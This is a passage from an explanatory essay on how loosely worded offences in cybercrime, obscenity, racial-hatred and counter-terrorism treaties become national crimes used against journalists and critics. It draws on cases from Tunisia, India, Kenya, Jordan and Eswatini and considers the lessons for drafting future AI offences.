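# Vague crimes in technology treaties and what they mean for AI law

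## How a treaty offence becomes a national crime

During a discussion of migrants from sub-Saharan Africa on Tunisian television in May 2024, the lawyer Sonia Dahmani asked sarcastically, "What extraordinary country are we talking about?" A court in Tunis treated the remark as false news and sentenced her to a year in prison under Decree-Law 54, the country's cybercrime law (JURIST, *Tunisia columnist and lawyer Sonia Dahmani sentenced to one year in prison*, 2024). She left prison in November 2025 after more than 18 months, but she still faces prosecutions and prison sentences under the same law, according to a Committee to Protect Journalists statement in allAfrica's *Tunisia* (2026).

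A cybercrime law punishes offences committed against computers or with their help. More than 150 countries have one, according to a count cited in *Cybercrime Laws* (Brouillette, Wiseman and Simiyu, 2025), a study for the International Press Institute. Some of the crimes in these laws come from treaty offences, which are acts that a treaty obliges its parties to make crimes in their own law. If the treaty describes an act loosely, or leaves a key term for each state to define, a government can write a statute that reaches journalists, critics or security researchers and still present it as a treaty obligation.

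Four treaties matter most here. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened its Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention, for signature in 2001. States outside Europe may also join, and 78 states were parties by early 2025. The League of Arab States followed in 2010 with the Arab Convention on Combating Information Technology Offences, which also covers pornography and terrorism. The African Union's Malabo Convention of 2014 covers cybercrime, data protection and electronic commerce. The newest is the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, or Hanoi Convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. It also provides for states to share electronic evidence of other serious crimes.

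### Negotiation, signature, ratification

The wording of a treaty offence depends on what the negotiating states will accept. A committee of experts negotiated the Budapest Convention from April 1997 to December 2000, in ten plenary meetings and fifteen meetings of a drafting group. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), the official commentary on the treaty, a ban on distributing racist propaganda through computer systems had significant support, but some delegations objected strongly on grounds of free expression. The drafters left the ban out and proposed a separate protocol for it.

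When negotiators cannot agree on what a word means, they can also use a delegated definition, which keeps the word in the treaty and lets each state define it in national law. Every offence in the Budapest Convention requires that the person acted "intentionally", and the drafters agreed to leave the exact meaning of that word to national interpretation. They also let each state decide what counts as "serious" in the offence of seriously hindering a computer system.

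The Hanoi Convention was more contested. *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) traces it to a draft that Russia sent to UN members in 2017. Two years later the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start negotiations, with the United States and Europe opposed. The talks began in 2022, but states did not agree on which crimes the treaty would cover until the last session, in August 2024. In that session Iran, with Russian support, forced seven rounds of voting to try to remove human rights safeguards. Only about twenty countries sided with Iran each time, and the safeguards stayed in the treaty.

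Signature comes next. A government that signs declares that it intends to join and must not undermine the treaty in the meantime, but it does not yet have to pass a new criminal law. That duty begins once the state has ratified the treaty and the treaty is in force. Ratification is the formal consent to be bound, and in most countries it needs a vote in parliament. The Hanoi Convention has 96 signatories and three of the forty ratifications it needs to take effect, according to Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026). A state may also ratify with reservations, which are statements that exclude or alter a provision for that state alone. Russia, which began the process that led to the convention, intends to ratify with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* (2026).

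States that did not help negotiate the Budapest Convention join through a different process, called accession. The Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding* lists the steps, starting with a law, or at least a draft, which indicates that the country has implemented the treaty or is likely to. The government then writes to ask for an invitation, which the existing parties must agree to. A national cybercrime law may therefore be older than the country's treaty obligations, so the date of joining is a poor guide to whether the treaty shaped the law.

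### Why the treaty itself punishes nobody

The central sentence of a criminal treaty hardly varies. *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (European Commission, 2025) reproduces the final text of the Hanoi Convention, in which the article on each crime obliges every party to take whatever "legislative and other measures" it needs to make the conduct a crime under its own law. This obligation falls on states rather than individuals, and the sentence contains no prison term that a judge could impose. Under the principle of legality, criminal courts may also punish a person only under law that already made the act a crime when that person did it. Some constitutions turn a ratified treaty into domestic law automatically, but even there a clause like this one normally needs a statute before anyone can stand trial. Genocide and a few other crimes are exceptions, because international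 courts can try them directly under international law. A state that ratifies the treaty and then passes no law breaches its obligation to the other parties, and the people the treaty was aimed at go free unless an older law already covers them.

A parliament usually makes the national law, but not always. President Kais Saied introduced Tunisia's Decree-Law 54 in September 2022, according to *Sonia Dahmani*, CPJ's profile of the lawyer.

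The treaty sets a minimum for what the legislature must pass. The Budapest drafters described their list as a "common minimum standard" and as a consensus "not excluding extensions in domestic law". A parliament may define a treaty offence more widely than the treaty does, or it may create an added offence, which is a crime the treaty does not require. A single statute can punish breaking into a computer in one article and spreading false news in the next, without indicating that the treaty requires only the first.

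States also have some room to define a crime more narrowly than the treaty does. The Budapest drafters understood that parties might leave out petty misconduct, and several articles list optional conditions that narrow the crime. The articles that define the crimes do not limit how broadly states may define them. Any limit comes from human rights law, which Article 6 of the Hanoi Convention obliges parties to respect when they carry out the treaty. The Budapest drafters asked for national laws with "as much clarity and specificity as possible", so that people could foresee what would bring a criminal sanction. But this request appears in the Explanatory Report, which by its own terms is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so a state does not break the convention merely by ignoring it.

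### The parts of an offence

Lawyers divide a crime into the conduct, the circumstances that make the conduct wrongful, any result that must follow, the mental element (what the accused must have known or intended) and the penalty. A treaty fixes some of these parts and leaves others open, as illegal access to a computer, the basic hacking offence, shows.

| Part | What the Hanoi Convention requires | What each state may add or decide |
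|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Access to the whole or any part of a system | How to phrase "access" in its own law |
| Circumstances | The access is "without right" | That the person got past security measures; that the system was connected to another |
| Result | None | Whether to require one is not among the listed options |
| Mental element | The person acted intentionally | An intent to obtain data, or another dishonest or criminal intent |
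| Penalty | No figure in the article | The length of the prison term |

The result row is empty because the offence requires no result. Someone who enters a system and leaves without copying or damaging anything has still completed the crime. The Budapest drafters recorded the objection that mere intrusion sometimes creates no danger, and that hacking has at times alerted owners to weaknesses in their systems. They responded by offering the optional conditions. Words and clauses that narrow an offence in this way are called qualifiers. "Without right" and "intentionally" are also qualifiers, but they are compulsory.

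Countries can comply with the treaty and still differ on whether the same act is a crime. For example, a person finds a company's server with no password on it, opens it without asking and reports the problem to the company. This is not a crime in a country that requires a breach of security measures, because there were none to breach, or in one that requires dishonest intent. In a country that adopted only the compulsory part of the offence, it depends on whether the access was "without right". The Explanatory Report excludes access to a system that is open to the public and testing that the owner has authorised, but it does not settle whether a server left unlocked by mistake counts as open.

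The Council of Europe's *Provisions of the draft UN treaty (version 7 August 2024)* compares the UN text with the 2001 Budapest Convention, and the two versions of the illegal access offence are nearly identical. The UN negotiators replaced "computer system" with a longer phrase about information and communications technology, and widened "dishonest intent" to "dishonest or criminal intent". They kept almost everything else, including the parts that states had disagreed about in 2001.

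### Crimes against computers and crimes of speech

A cyber-dependent crime is one that a person can commit only with a computer, such as illegal access, spreading malware or flooding a website with traffic until it fails. A cyber-enabled crime is an older crime that someone commits with a computer's help. Most of the nine Budapest offences are cyber-dependent, but computer-related forgery and fraud are cyber-enabled.

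Content offences, which are crimes that consist of saying, publishing or sharing something, can fall on either side of this division. Dahmani was convicted of one. Most are cyber-enabled, since defamation and sedition are much older than computers. Not all of them are suspect. Both conventions require states to punish the distribution of child sexual abuse material, and the Hanoi Convention also requires them to punish the sharing of intimate images without consent. But because a content offence doesn't centre on an act such as a break-in or the theft of money, a court has to judge the words or images themselves. Whether speech is criminal therefore depends almost entirely on how the law defines the forbidden content.

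Brouillette and colleagues argue that the problem with cybercrime laws began when they expanded from cyber-dependent to cyber-enabled crimes, which made it possible to punish a wide range of expression. They reviewed laws in 30 countries, all chosen because the use of such laws against journalists was rising there. Their review is therefore good evidence of how these laws are used against journalists, but not of how common the problem is among the 150 or so countries that have them. Their argument is also too broad, because the problem lies mainly with cyber-enabled crimes that are content offences, and with loosely worded ones such as "cyberstalking" that prosecutors can use as if they were. Online fraud is cyber-enabled too, but few people would call a well-drafted fraud offence a threat to the press.

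### The charge, and help from abroad

Prosecutors charge the accused under the national statute rather than the treaty. Showing that the statute goes further than the treaty is not in itself a defence, because the treaty allows this. The better arguments are that the statute violates the constitution or human rights law, and their success depends on the country's courts.

The treaty matters again if the suspect or the evidence is abroad. Prosecutors may then ask another state to hand the suspect over (extradition) or to obtain evidence such as account records (mutual legal assistance). Under the rule of dual criminality, many states grant these requests only if the conduct is a crime in both states. The two crimes need not have the same name, as long as both cover what the person did. States tend to insist on this rule more for extradition than for evidence, where many treaties let them waive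 it.

Common treaty offences make the test easier to meet, which Propp and Kennedy-Mayo count among the purposes of such provisions. If both countries have made illegal access a crime, a request about a stolen password will usually pass. A request about a sarcastic remark on television should fail in a country with no crime of false news. The wording of a treaty offence therefore has effects beyond the state that misuses it. Once a content offence is in the treaty, every party must enact some version of it, so a country that would have refused to help may now have the matching crime in its own law. Qualifiers make the test harder to meet. If the requested state punishes access only where someone got past a security measure, it can refuse a request about the unlocked server.

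### Why AI law is exposed

States are now discussing a supplementary protocol that could add offences to the Hanoi Convention, including some that involve AI. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI and has a catch-all clause for other intentional unlawful acts that cause substantial harm through computer systems. "False information" is close to the term on which the Tunisian court convicted Dahmani, and specifying the use of AI does not define it.

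There is a case for adding no new offences for AI. The Budapest Convention uses technology-neutral language so that its offences cover later inventions, and a person who breaks into a server with an AI system already commits illegal access. Anjum and Abdalla make the same point about the Hanoi Convention. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway and New Zealand have all urged restraint, and the EU wants any new offence to be clearly defined and narrowly focused. This argument is strong for fraud and hacking but weaker for conduct that no existing offence describes, such as building an AI system that a future treaty might forbid. Negotiators would have to write new wording for that conduct. If the history of illegal access is any guide, they will borrow heavily from cybercrime law, and could bring over its vague terms along with its clear ones. Spillover here means this movement of wording,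 or of habits of use, from one field of law into another.

How much this should worry the people who write AI treaties depends on how far treaties are to blame for prosecutions like Dahmani's. If loose treaty wording leads to these prosecutions, better wording in an AI treaty should prevent much of the harm. If governments mostly add the abusive offences themselves, even a carefully worded treaty will protect fewer people than its drafters hope, and the limits on what states may add will matter more than the definitions.

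## Vague, overbroad and undefined offences

Critics of cybercrime laws tend to call every fault "vague", but drafters need to know which fault an offence has, because fixing one can leave the others in place. Strictly, an offence is vague if a person can't tell from its wording what it forbids. An overbroad offence may be perfectly clear, but it also covers lawful or protected conduct. People also complain of vagueness when a treaty leaves a term for national law to define, or when an offence lacks a qualifier that would have narrowed it.

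### Four defects and their repairs

Brouillette and colleagues found that cybercrime laws often ban content that upsets "public order", "public morality" or "peace and tranquillity" and define these terms poorly or not at all. Neither a journalist who covers a strike nor a police officer who reads the report can tell from such words whether it is a crime. Legislatures have to replace these terms with something a court can check, such as a call for violence.

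The problem with section 78 of Cameroon's 2010 cybercrime law is its breadth. It punishes anyone who publishes information electronically "without being able to attest its veracity" or prove it true. The penalty is six months to two years in prison, a fine of five to ten million CFA francs, or both. A reporter whose only source refuses to come forward can commit the crime with an accurate story. Global Partners Digital's *Assessing Cybercrime Laws from a Human Rights Perspective*, a guide for legislators and campaigners, lists the section as bad practice but describes it too narrowly, as a ban on false information. Few readers would struggle to understand the section, so defining "information" would not help. The legislature would have to narrow the offence, for instance by requiring the prosecutor to prove that the statement was false and did harm.

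A delegated definition can be clear to everyone it affects. The Budapest Convention's offence on child sexual abuse material depends on the word "minor". As Global Partners Digital explains, the convention suggests an age limit of 18 but lets each state choose a lower one, down to 16. People in any one country can look up the age, and the minimum of 16 keeps the differences between countries small. The convention also lets states punish damage to data only where it causes "serious harm", but it sets no minimum for that term. States choose the meaning and should notify the Council of Europe. The Hanoi Convention also delegates the definition of "serious crime", which depends on the maximum sentence in national law, and the consequences are much larger. A national parliament cannot fix this kind of problem for the other parties. The negotiators have to agree on a definition, or at least on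 limits to what states may choose.

Kenya's Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 contains two offences of publishing false information. According to Brouillette and colleagues, one covers people who intentionally publish "false, misleading or fictitious data", and the other covers people who knowingly publish false information "that leads to panic, chaos or unrest". Both require intent or knowledge, but the first has no qualifier about consequences, so a person can commit it without harming anyone. The qualifier in the second did not protect the blogger Robert Alai from arrest. Police charged him under both sections after he questioned the government's COVID-19 case numbers, which suggests that adding the missing words to the first offence, the obvious repair, may not be enough.

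A new qualifier can itself be vague. Pakistan added section 26A to its cybercrime law in early 2025, with the stated aim of defining disinformation more clearly. The section sets a penalty of up to three years in prison for sending information that the sender knows or believes to be false and likely to cause "a sense of public fear, panic, disorder or unrest". Brouillette and colleagues consider the 2025 provisions as vague and overbroad as the old ones. That is a little harsh on the mental element, which spares people who repeat a falsehood in good faith, but the harm requirement is vague because almost any bad news can create a sense of fear.

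A qualifier missing from one article may still appear elsewhere in the law. Romania's article on interfering with computer systems does not mention intent, but Global Partners Digital points out that the country's criminal code requires it.

### The legal tests

The principle of legality applies to every crime, including hacking. Its best-known statement is Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty that most states have joined. The article's opening paragraph, reproduced in *ICCPR Article 15 (1)* by Cambodia's Khmer Rouge tribunal (the ECCC), bans convicting people under later laws and imposing a heavier penalty than the law allowed at the time. The paragraph does not mention clarity, but lawyers read into it a requirement that offences be clear and precise, because if nobody could tell what an offence covered until a judge ruled on it, the judge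 has in effect created the crime after the act. States may not suspend Article 15 even in a public emergency.

Content offences must also satisfy Article 19 of the covenant, which protects freedom of expression and allows restrictions only on three conditions. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) sets out how the experts who monitor the covenant interpret them:

- The restriction must be "provided by law". A rule counts as law only if people can adjust their conduct to it and if it does not give officials "unfettered discretion".
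- It must serve a listed purpose, namely the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals.
- It must be necessary and proportionate. The government has to use the least intrusive measure that works, and to show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat".

A ban on upsetting "public order" fails the first condition. Cameroon's section 78 probably meets that condition but fails the third, because it punishes accurate reports that threaten nobody. Kenya's offence without a harm requirement has the same weakness. When a treaty leaves a definition to states, none of the three conditions applies until a state writes the definition into national law.

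Article 19 itself mentions "public order", but as a purpose that a restriction must serve. A government that relies on it must still write a precise rule and demonstrate the threat. A government that simply makes it a crime to upset public order has done neither.

In Europe, the usual starting point for deciding how precise a law must be is the European Court of Human Rights' 1979 *Sunday Times* case. English courts had stopped the newspaper from publishing an article about thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, while claims against the company Distillers were pending. The newspaper argued that the law of contempt of court was too uncertain to count as law. The European Court held that people must be able to foresee the consequences of an action to a reasonable degree, with legal advice if necessary. It did not require certainty, and accepted that many laws are inevitably vague to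 some extent.

The Strasbourg court then applied this test generously. The judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had relied on different principles, and the Strasbourg court had "certain doubts" about how precisely one of them had been formulated. But a standard legal reference work had described such a rule, and the editor's lawyers had warned that this article differed from earlier ones. The court decided that the newspaper could have foreseen a risk and that this was enough. The newspaper won on another ground, because the court found the ban unnecessary in a democratic society.

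A requirement that people be able to foresee a risk is easy to meet, because in a country where police regularly arrest critics for false news, every critic can foresee the risk of arrest. In *Silver and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a case about prisoners' letters, the European Court of Human Rights held that a law giving officials discretion must indicate how far that discretion goes, which partly remedies the problem.

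Under the US void-for-vagueness doctrine, a criminal statute is invalid if ordinary people cannot understand what it prohibits or if it encourages arbitrary enforcement. The Supreme Court's *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) applied this doctrine to a California law that required people loitering on the streets to identify themselves to police, which a state court had interpreted as requiring "credible and reliable" identification. Officers had detained or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in less than two years, although prosecutors charged him only twice and secured one conviction. The court considered preventing arbitrary enforcement the more important part of the doctrine, since legislatures must give the police at least "minimal guidelines". It quoted an 1876 warning about laws that set "a net large enough to catch all possible offenders" and leave the courts to sort them out.

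California's lawyers conceded that a person broke the law unless the officer was satisfied with the identification. Depending on the officer, a jogger without papers might only have to give a name and address, or might have to answer questions about the route. Seven of the nine justices found the law void. Justice White, in dissent, argued that a court should not strike down a law as vague on its face unless it is vague in every possible application. The majority rejected this, partly because criminal penalties call for a higher standard of certainty. It also described vagueness and overbreadth as "logically related and similar doctrines", so American cases are not always a good guide to telling them apart.

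Media Defence's *Cybercrimes* describes a 2014 case in which the Philippine Supreme Court objected to a similar qualifier. The country's cybercrime law let the authorities collect, in real time, traffic data such as the origin and time of messages, but only for "specified communications". The court struck down the power as overbroad because the agencies themselves would specify the communications, so the phrase did not limit them.

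### Section 66A and Shreya Singhal

Section 66A of India's Information Technology Act took effect in October 2009. No cybercrime treaty required it, as India had not joined the Budapest Convention. The Supreme Court of India traced the wording to a 1935 British law about telephone messages, which makes it an early example of spillover from one technology to another. One clause, which had no mental element and required no harm, punished anyone who used a computer or phone to send information that was "grossly offensive" or had "menacing character". Another clause covered information that the sender knew to be false and sent to cause annoyance, inconvenience, insult or one of several other effects. The maximum sentence was three years in prison (Human Rights Watch, *Big Win for Online Speech in India*, 2015).

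Police used the section against ordinary political comment. *Case Law, India, Shreya Singhal v Union of India* (McCully, 2015) discusses ten cases that drew attention to the problem before the ruling, many involving people who had criticised politicians on social networks. One of those arrested, Renu Srinivasan, had liked a friend's Facebook post.

On 24 March 2015 the court struck down the whole section. It reasoned that a message which grossly offends one person may not offend another, and it cited British cases to show that judges also disagree about what is grossly offensive. In one, lower courts had acquitted a man who left racist messages at the office of his member of parliament, but the House of Lords found the messages grossly offensive. The Indian court concluded that if trained judges reach opposite conclusions on the same facts, citizens and police officers have no workable standard.

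The court's treatment of "annoyance" is more useful to drafters because it shows that a loose word can be acceptable in a criminal offence if the rest of the offence is narrow. India's Penal Code already used the word, and the court did not object to it there. One offence covered only annoyance from obscene acts or songs, and another covered only annoyance by a drunk person in a public place or while trespassing. Both described conduct that a court could identify. Section 66A had no comparable limits, so the sender's guilt depended on the effect the message was meant to have, however trivial.

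The section was overbroad as well as vague. The court said it could cover "virtually any opinion on any subject". The government defended it as a protection of public order, but the section did not require a message to have any tendency to cause disorder. The court held that public order could justify restricting incitement, but not discussion or advocacy, however unpopular. The government also promised to apply the section reasonably, but the judges replied that such a promise could not bind a later government.

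The ruling did not end the prosecutions. More than seven years later, in *Peoples Union for Civil Liberties versus Union of India* (2022), the Supreme Court of India reviewed a national status report and found that people were still facing charges under section 66A. The court ordered references to the section deleted from all pending cases and told police chiefs to stop registering complaints under it, though charges under other laws could continue. It also required any publication that quotes the section to tell readers that it is unconstitutional. This last requirement suggests that some officers kept using the section because they didn't know it had been struck down and their texts still printed it as valid law. But the court did not examine the cause, and deliberate misuse may also have played a part.

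### When open wording is defensible

No legislature can write offences entirely in exact words, because general words have a core of clear cases and an edge where people reasonably disagree. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this open texture in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car but may or may not cover a bicycle. The Budapest Convention's "computer system", a device that processes data automatically under a program, plainly covers a laptop, but lawyers could argue about a washing machine. An unclear edge is tolerable in a criminal offence because people who want to obey the law can stay well away from it. That is harder with "grossly offensive". Hardly anyone would dispute that the term covers a racist threat, but it's hard to name a political joke that is certain to be safe.

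Changing technology is another reason for open wording. The European Court of Human Rights warned in the *Sunday Times* case that seeking certainty can make law too rigid to keep pace with change, and Global Partners Digital recommends technology-neutral language like the Budapest Convention's. This justifies open wording for the tools a criminal might use, but not for the wrongful act itself. An offence of spreading "harmful content", for example, could cover every future technology and still leave unclear which content is illegal.

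Courts can also narrow a vague text, and sometimes they do it well. But this depends on independent judges, and it usually comes too late for the first people charged. It can also fail, as it did when the California court tried to narrow the identification law and the US Supreme Court still found the result too vague. Treaty drafters have less reason than a national parliament to rely on judges, because every country that joins will enforce their offence, including countries where judges rarely rule against the government.

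Looser wording is easier to defend outside criminal law. In *Silver*, the European Court of Human Rights gave particular weight to the danger of rigid rules because prison staff were screening about ten million letters a year. The US Supreme Court also applies a less strict vagueness test to business regulation. A rule that AI developers must control "unreasonable risks" might therefore be acceptable as a licence condition but too vague for an offence that carries a prison term.

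Diplomats also have a reason to be vague, because they need words every government can sign. The Budapest drafters left the meaning of "intentionally" to national law, which did little damage because criminal courts everywhere have long experience with intent. Leaving "minor" partly open was also defensible, because states could not set the age limit below 16. Such compromises are much harder to justify when the disputed word describes the whole crime. The UN Human Rights Committee lists "extremist activity" and "glorifying" terrorism among the offences that states should define clearly. If governments agree to punish extremism without agreeing on what it is, each can treat its own critics as extremists and cite the treaty. Negotiators who cannot agree on a definition can leave the offence out, as the Budapest drafters did with racist propaganda.

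## Speech offences in earlier treaties

Long before the first cybercrime treaty, governments agreed to punish obscene publications without defining "obscene". Later texts treated racial hatred and terrorism in much the same way, and these offences matter far more to political speech.

### Obscenity

A League of Nations conference drew up the convention on obscene publications in Geneva in 1923. The original text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Suppression of the Circulation of and Traffic in Obscene Publications* (1926), obliges parties to punish people who make, import, advertise or distribute "obscene writings, drawings, prints, paintings" and other listed items, ending with "any other obscene objects". No article defines "obscene", and the 1947 amendments, which the United Nations published in 1950, did not add a definition. The person must have acted for trade, distribution or public exhibition,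 so the offence does not cover someone who keeps a book at home. But the basic offence does not require knowledge, intent or harm.

India's Penal Code had banned the sale of obscene books since 1860. In 1925 the legislature replaced section 292 with a longer version to give effect to the convention. In December 1959 a test purchaser bought an uncut copy of D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover* at a Bombay bookstall. A magistrate fined the stall's four partners 20 rupees each. One of them appealed, arguing that the section was vague and that the prosecution should have to prove that a bookseller knew a book was obscene.

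In *Ranjit D. Udeshi v. State of Maharashtra* (1964), the Supreme Court of India rejected both arguments. The judges feared that requiring knowledge would give offenders "an almost impenetrable defence". They considered "obscene" a well-understood word even though people disagree about what it covers. They mentioned that Lawrence himself had thought *Jane Eyre* pornographic, an example that supports the bookseller's position more than their own.

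The convention is only partly responsible for this result. India took the word from an English statute, and the court took its test, whether a work tends to "deprave and corrupt" susceptible readers, from an English judgment of 1868. India also added an exception for religious works, which the convention lacks. But the convention gave legislators no reason to define the word or to require knowledge. A speaker in the Rajya Sabha (1967), the upper house of India's parliament, complained that the code still had no definition. In *Devidas Ramachandra Tuljapurkar v. State of Maharashtra*, in 2015, the Supreme Court had to decide whether section 292 could apply to a poem about Gandhi that a bank union's magazine had printed in 1994, and it let the case against the poet continue.

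When signing the convention, Denmark's delegate declared that the acts it covered were punishable in Denmark only if they fell within an existing article of the Danish penal code. Denmark left anyway in 1967, and West Germany followed in 1974. According to the United Nations' record of the same title, the German government explained that it had replaced its general ban on obscene publications with narrower rules, for example on violent pornography and on protecting minors, and that the new law departed from the treaty. Since the convention never defined "obscene", the government could perhaps have argued that ordinary pornography no longer counted. It left instead, which suggests that an undefined term is less useful for narrowing what a country punishes than for expanding it.

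### Racial hatred

The racial discrimination convention of 1965, which most states have joined, has a wider content offence. Article 4 requires parties to punish all spreading of "ideas based on racial superiority or hatred", as well as incitement to racial discrimination and violence. The offence of spreading ideas requires neither intent nor any risk of harm. The article's main qualifier is that states must act "with due regard" to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and to the rights in the convention's Article 5, which include freedom of expression.

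Governments and UN experts have disagreed about how much that clause allows. Several Western governments read it as permission to punish less than the rest of the article demands. The committee that monitors the convention said in 1993 that a ban on spreading racist ideas is compatible with free expression. In 2013 it advised states to reserve criminal penalties for serious cases.

Independent courts in a democracy have convicted at least one journalist of the offence. In 1985 Jens Olaf Jersild interviewed members of a racist youth group, the Greenjackets, for Danish television. Danish courts convicted the young people for their remarks and Jersild for helping to spread them, under a provision that Denmark had amended to join the convention. In 1994 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by twelve votes to seven that Jersild's conviction violated freedom of expression, because the programme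 was meant to expose the group's racism, not to promote it. If the offence had required intent to stir up hatred, Jersild would have been protected years earlier.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is narrower. Article 20(2) covers advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred only if it "constitutes incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence", so an opinion that merely expresses contempt is not enough. *The Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime*, a briefing by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, rightly stresses that states must prohibit such advocacy by law but need not make it a crime. A civil claim or a broadcasting rule could satisfy the covenant. The UN Human Rights Committee also insists that any ban under Article 20 must pass the tests of legality, purpose and necessity in Article 19 of the covenant.

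Article 20(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is less carefully drafted. It bans "any propaganda for war" without defining propaganda or requiring incitement. The Nordic countries entered reservations to it.

### The Rabat test

Even in Article 20(2), "hatred", "hostility" and "incitement" leave a judge with a great deal to decide. The UN human rights office held four regional workshops on the problem, and experts adopted the results in Rabat, Morocco, in 2012. The Rabat Plan of Action tells courts and prosecutors to examine six things:

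- the context, such as recent violence between the groups involved;
- the speaker's status, since a minister or preacher has more influence than an unknown user;
- whether the speaker intended to incite the audience against a target group;
- the content and form of the speech, including how direct it was;
- how far it spread;
- how likely it was to cause harm.

This repairs two of the defects in the treaty wording. It adds a mental element that Article 20 does not state, and it ties the offence to a probable harm, so a court no longer has to judge the case by how hateful the words sound. Jersild's broadcast would have scored high on reach because it was on national television, but it would not have met the intent requirement.

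The test is less helpful with vagueness, because a judge assesses "context" and "status" after the event. They give only limited help to a speaker who wants to know in advance what is forbidden. The plan also does not bind states, although ARTICLE 19 calls it authoritative guidance and the European Court of Human Rights referred to it in its July 2018 judgment on the Russian punk group Pussy Riot. A court with little independence from the government can still recite all six factors and convict.

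### The protocol on racist material

The Budapest drafters left out a ban on racist propaganda, but a separate protocol added one in 2003. The protocol defines "racist and xenophobic material" as text, images or other representations of ideas that advocate, promote or incite hatred, discrimination or violence against people because of race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Religion is covered only when it is used as a pretext for one of these grounds. The definition makes clear which groups are protected, but "promotes hatred" is not much more exact than the wording of Article 20.

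The protocol covers the distribution of such material through computers, racist threats, racist insults, and the denial or justification of genocide. In each case the person must act "intentionally and without right". Its opt-outs vary with the offence:

- For distribution, a state may do without criminal penalties where the material promotes discrimination but not hatred or violence, if it offers another effective remedy. A state whose free-speech principles rule out even that remedy may exempt such cases altogether.
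- For insult, it may require that the victim was exposed to hatred, contempt or ridicule, or may decline the offence in whole or in part.
- For denial of genocide, it may require an intent to incite hatred, discrimination or violence, or may again decline.
- For threats, it has no opt-out, and few countries would want one.

ARTICLE 19 objects that the protocol deals only with criminal law and leaves no room for civil remedies. This fairly describes the other offences, but ARTICLE 19 overlooks the opt-out for distribution. The opt-outs made the protocol acceptable to European governments with different traditions, but they did not persuade the United States, which joined the Budapest Convention but not the protocol.

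### Terrorism after September 2001

The UN Security Council adopted resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The meeting lasted three minutes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). The resolution is not a treaty. The Council acted under the part of the UN Charter that lets it bind every member state, so governments did not have to sign or ratify the resolution and could not enter reservations.

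One paragraph requires states to punish people who fund terrorism, and it includes a proper mental element, since the funding must be wilful and the person must intend or know that the money will go to terrorist acts. Another paragraph requires states to ensure that "terrorist acts are established as serious criminal offences" and that the punishment reflects their seriousness, but it has no qualifiers and does not define a terrorist act. The operative paragraphs refer to human rights standards only in connection with refugees.

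The Council also set up a Counter-Terrorism Committee and asked every state to report to it within 90 days. In its report, Jordan cited penal code amendments dated 8 October 2001, ten days after the resolution. Amnesty International's *Jordan* described the new definition of terrorism as "extremely vague" and noted that the amendments were made by royal decree without going through parliament.

Amnesty International also found the definition similar to the one in the Arab Convention for the Suppression of Terrorism, an earlier regional treaty. Welchman's *Rocks, hard places and human rights* considers that convention before turning to the laws that Arab states passed after Security Council Resolution 1373. Jordan's government probably used the resolution as an occasion to act but took the wording from its own region. It had also restricted public assembly in August 2001, before the September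 11 attacks, so it did not need the Security Council to suggest limiting dissent.

The committee mostly pressed governments to punish more, so a government whose law punished too much could expect no questions from it. It later urged Jordan to revisit its law on terrorist financing, which did not appear to meet the resolution's requirements. The Government of Jordan (2006) acknowledged this in its reply and promised to strengthen its legislation. Human Rights Watch's *In the Name of Counter-Terrorism* (2003) reports that in March 2003 the committee's chair, the British ambassador Jeremy Greenstock, reminded governments that monitoring human rights was not the committee's job. It also reports that Britain had apparently told the UN Human Rights Committee that Britain's duties under 1373 took precedence over those under the covenant.

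Human Rights Watch (2012) reports that more than 140 countries had passed or revised counter-terrorism laws by 2012, compared with at least 51 that had such laws before the attacks. Cody's *Hijacking Counterterrorism* counts 142 countries and more than 260 laws in under a decade, but Cody collected the data with Human Rights Watch, so the two figures are not independent. Human Rights Watch attributes the new and revised laws largely to the Council's resolutions, but also mentions domestic attacks and pressure from countries such as the United States.

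Human Rights Watch found more than 130 laws that used terms such as "public order" without properly defining them. The cybercrime laws reviewed by Brouillette and colleagues do much the same. Five laws did not define a terrorist act at all. Tunisia's 2003 law included disturbing public order among the purposes that could make an offence terrorist, so it might have covered truck drivers who blocked a motorway.

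In 2005 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1624, which called on states to "prohibit by law incitement to commit a terrorist act or acts". It was milder than Resolution 1373 because it called on states to act without ordering them to, and it required their measures to comply with international law. However, it defined neither incitement nor terrorism, and its preamble repudiated the "glorification" of terrorist acts that may incite more of them. Human Rights Watch found more than 50 laws that punish speech that encourages, justifies or supports terrorism without inciting it.

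### Two prosecutions

Swaziland, now Eswatini, passed its Suppression of Terrorism Act in 2008, after an attempted bombing, and used it to ban the main opposition party, PUDEMO. The police arrested the party's leader, Mario Masuku, that year for a statement that allegedly gave "support to the commission of a terrorist act". A court acquitted him after 340 days in detention. In 2010 the authorities held him again for several hours for mentioning PUDEMO at the funeral of a man who had died in custody after being arrested for wearing the party's T-shirt.

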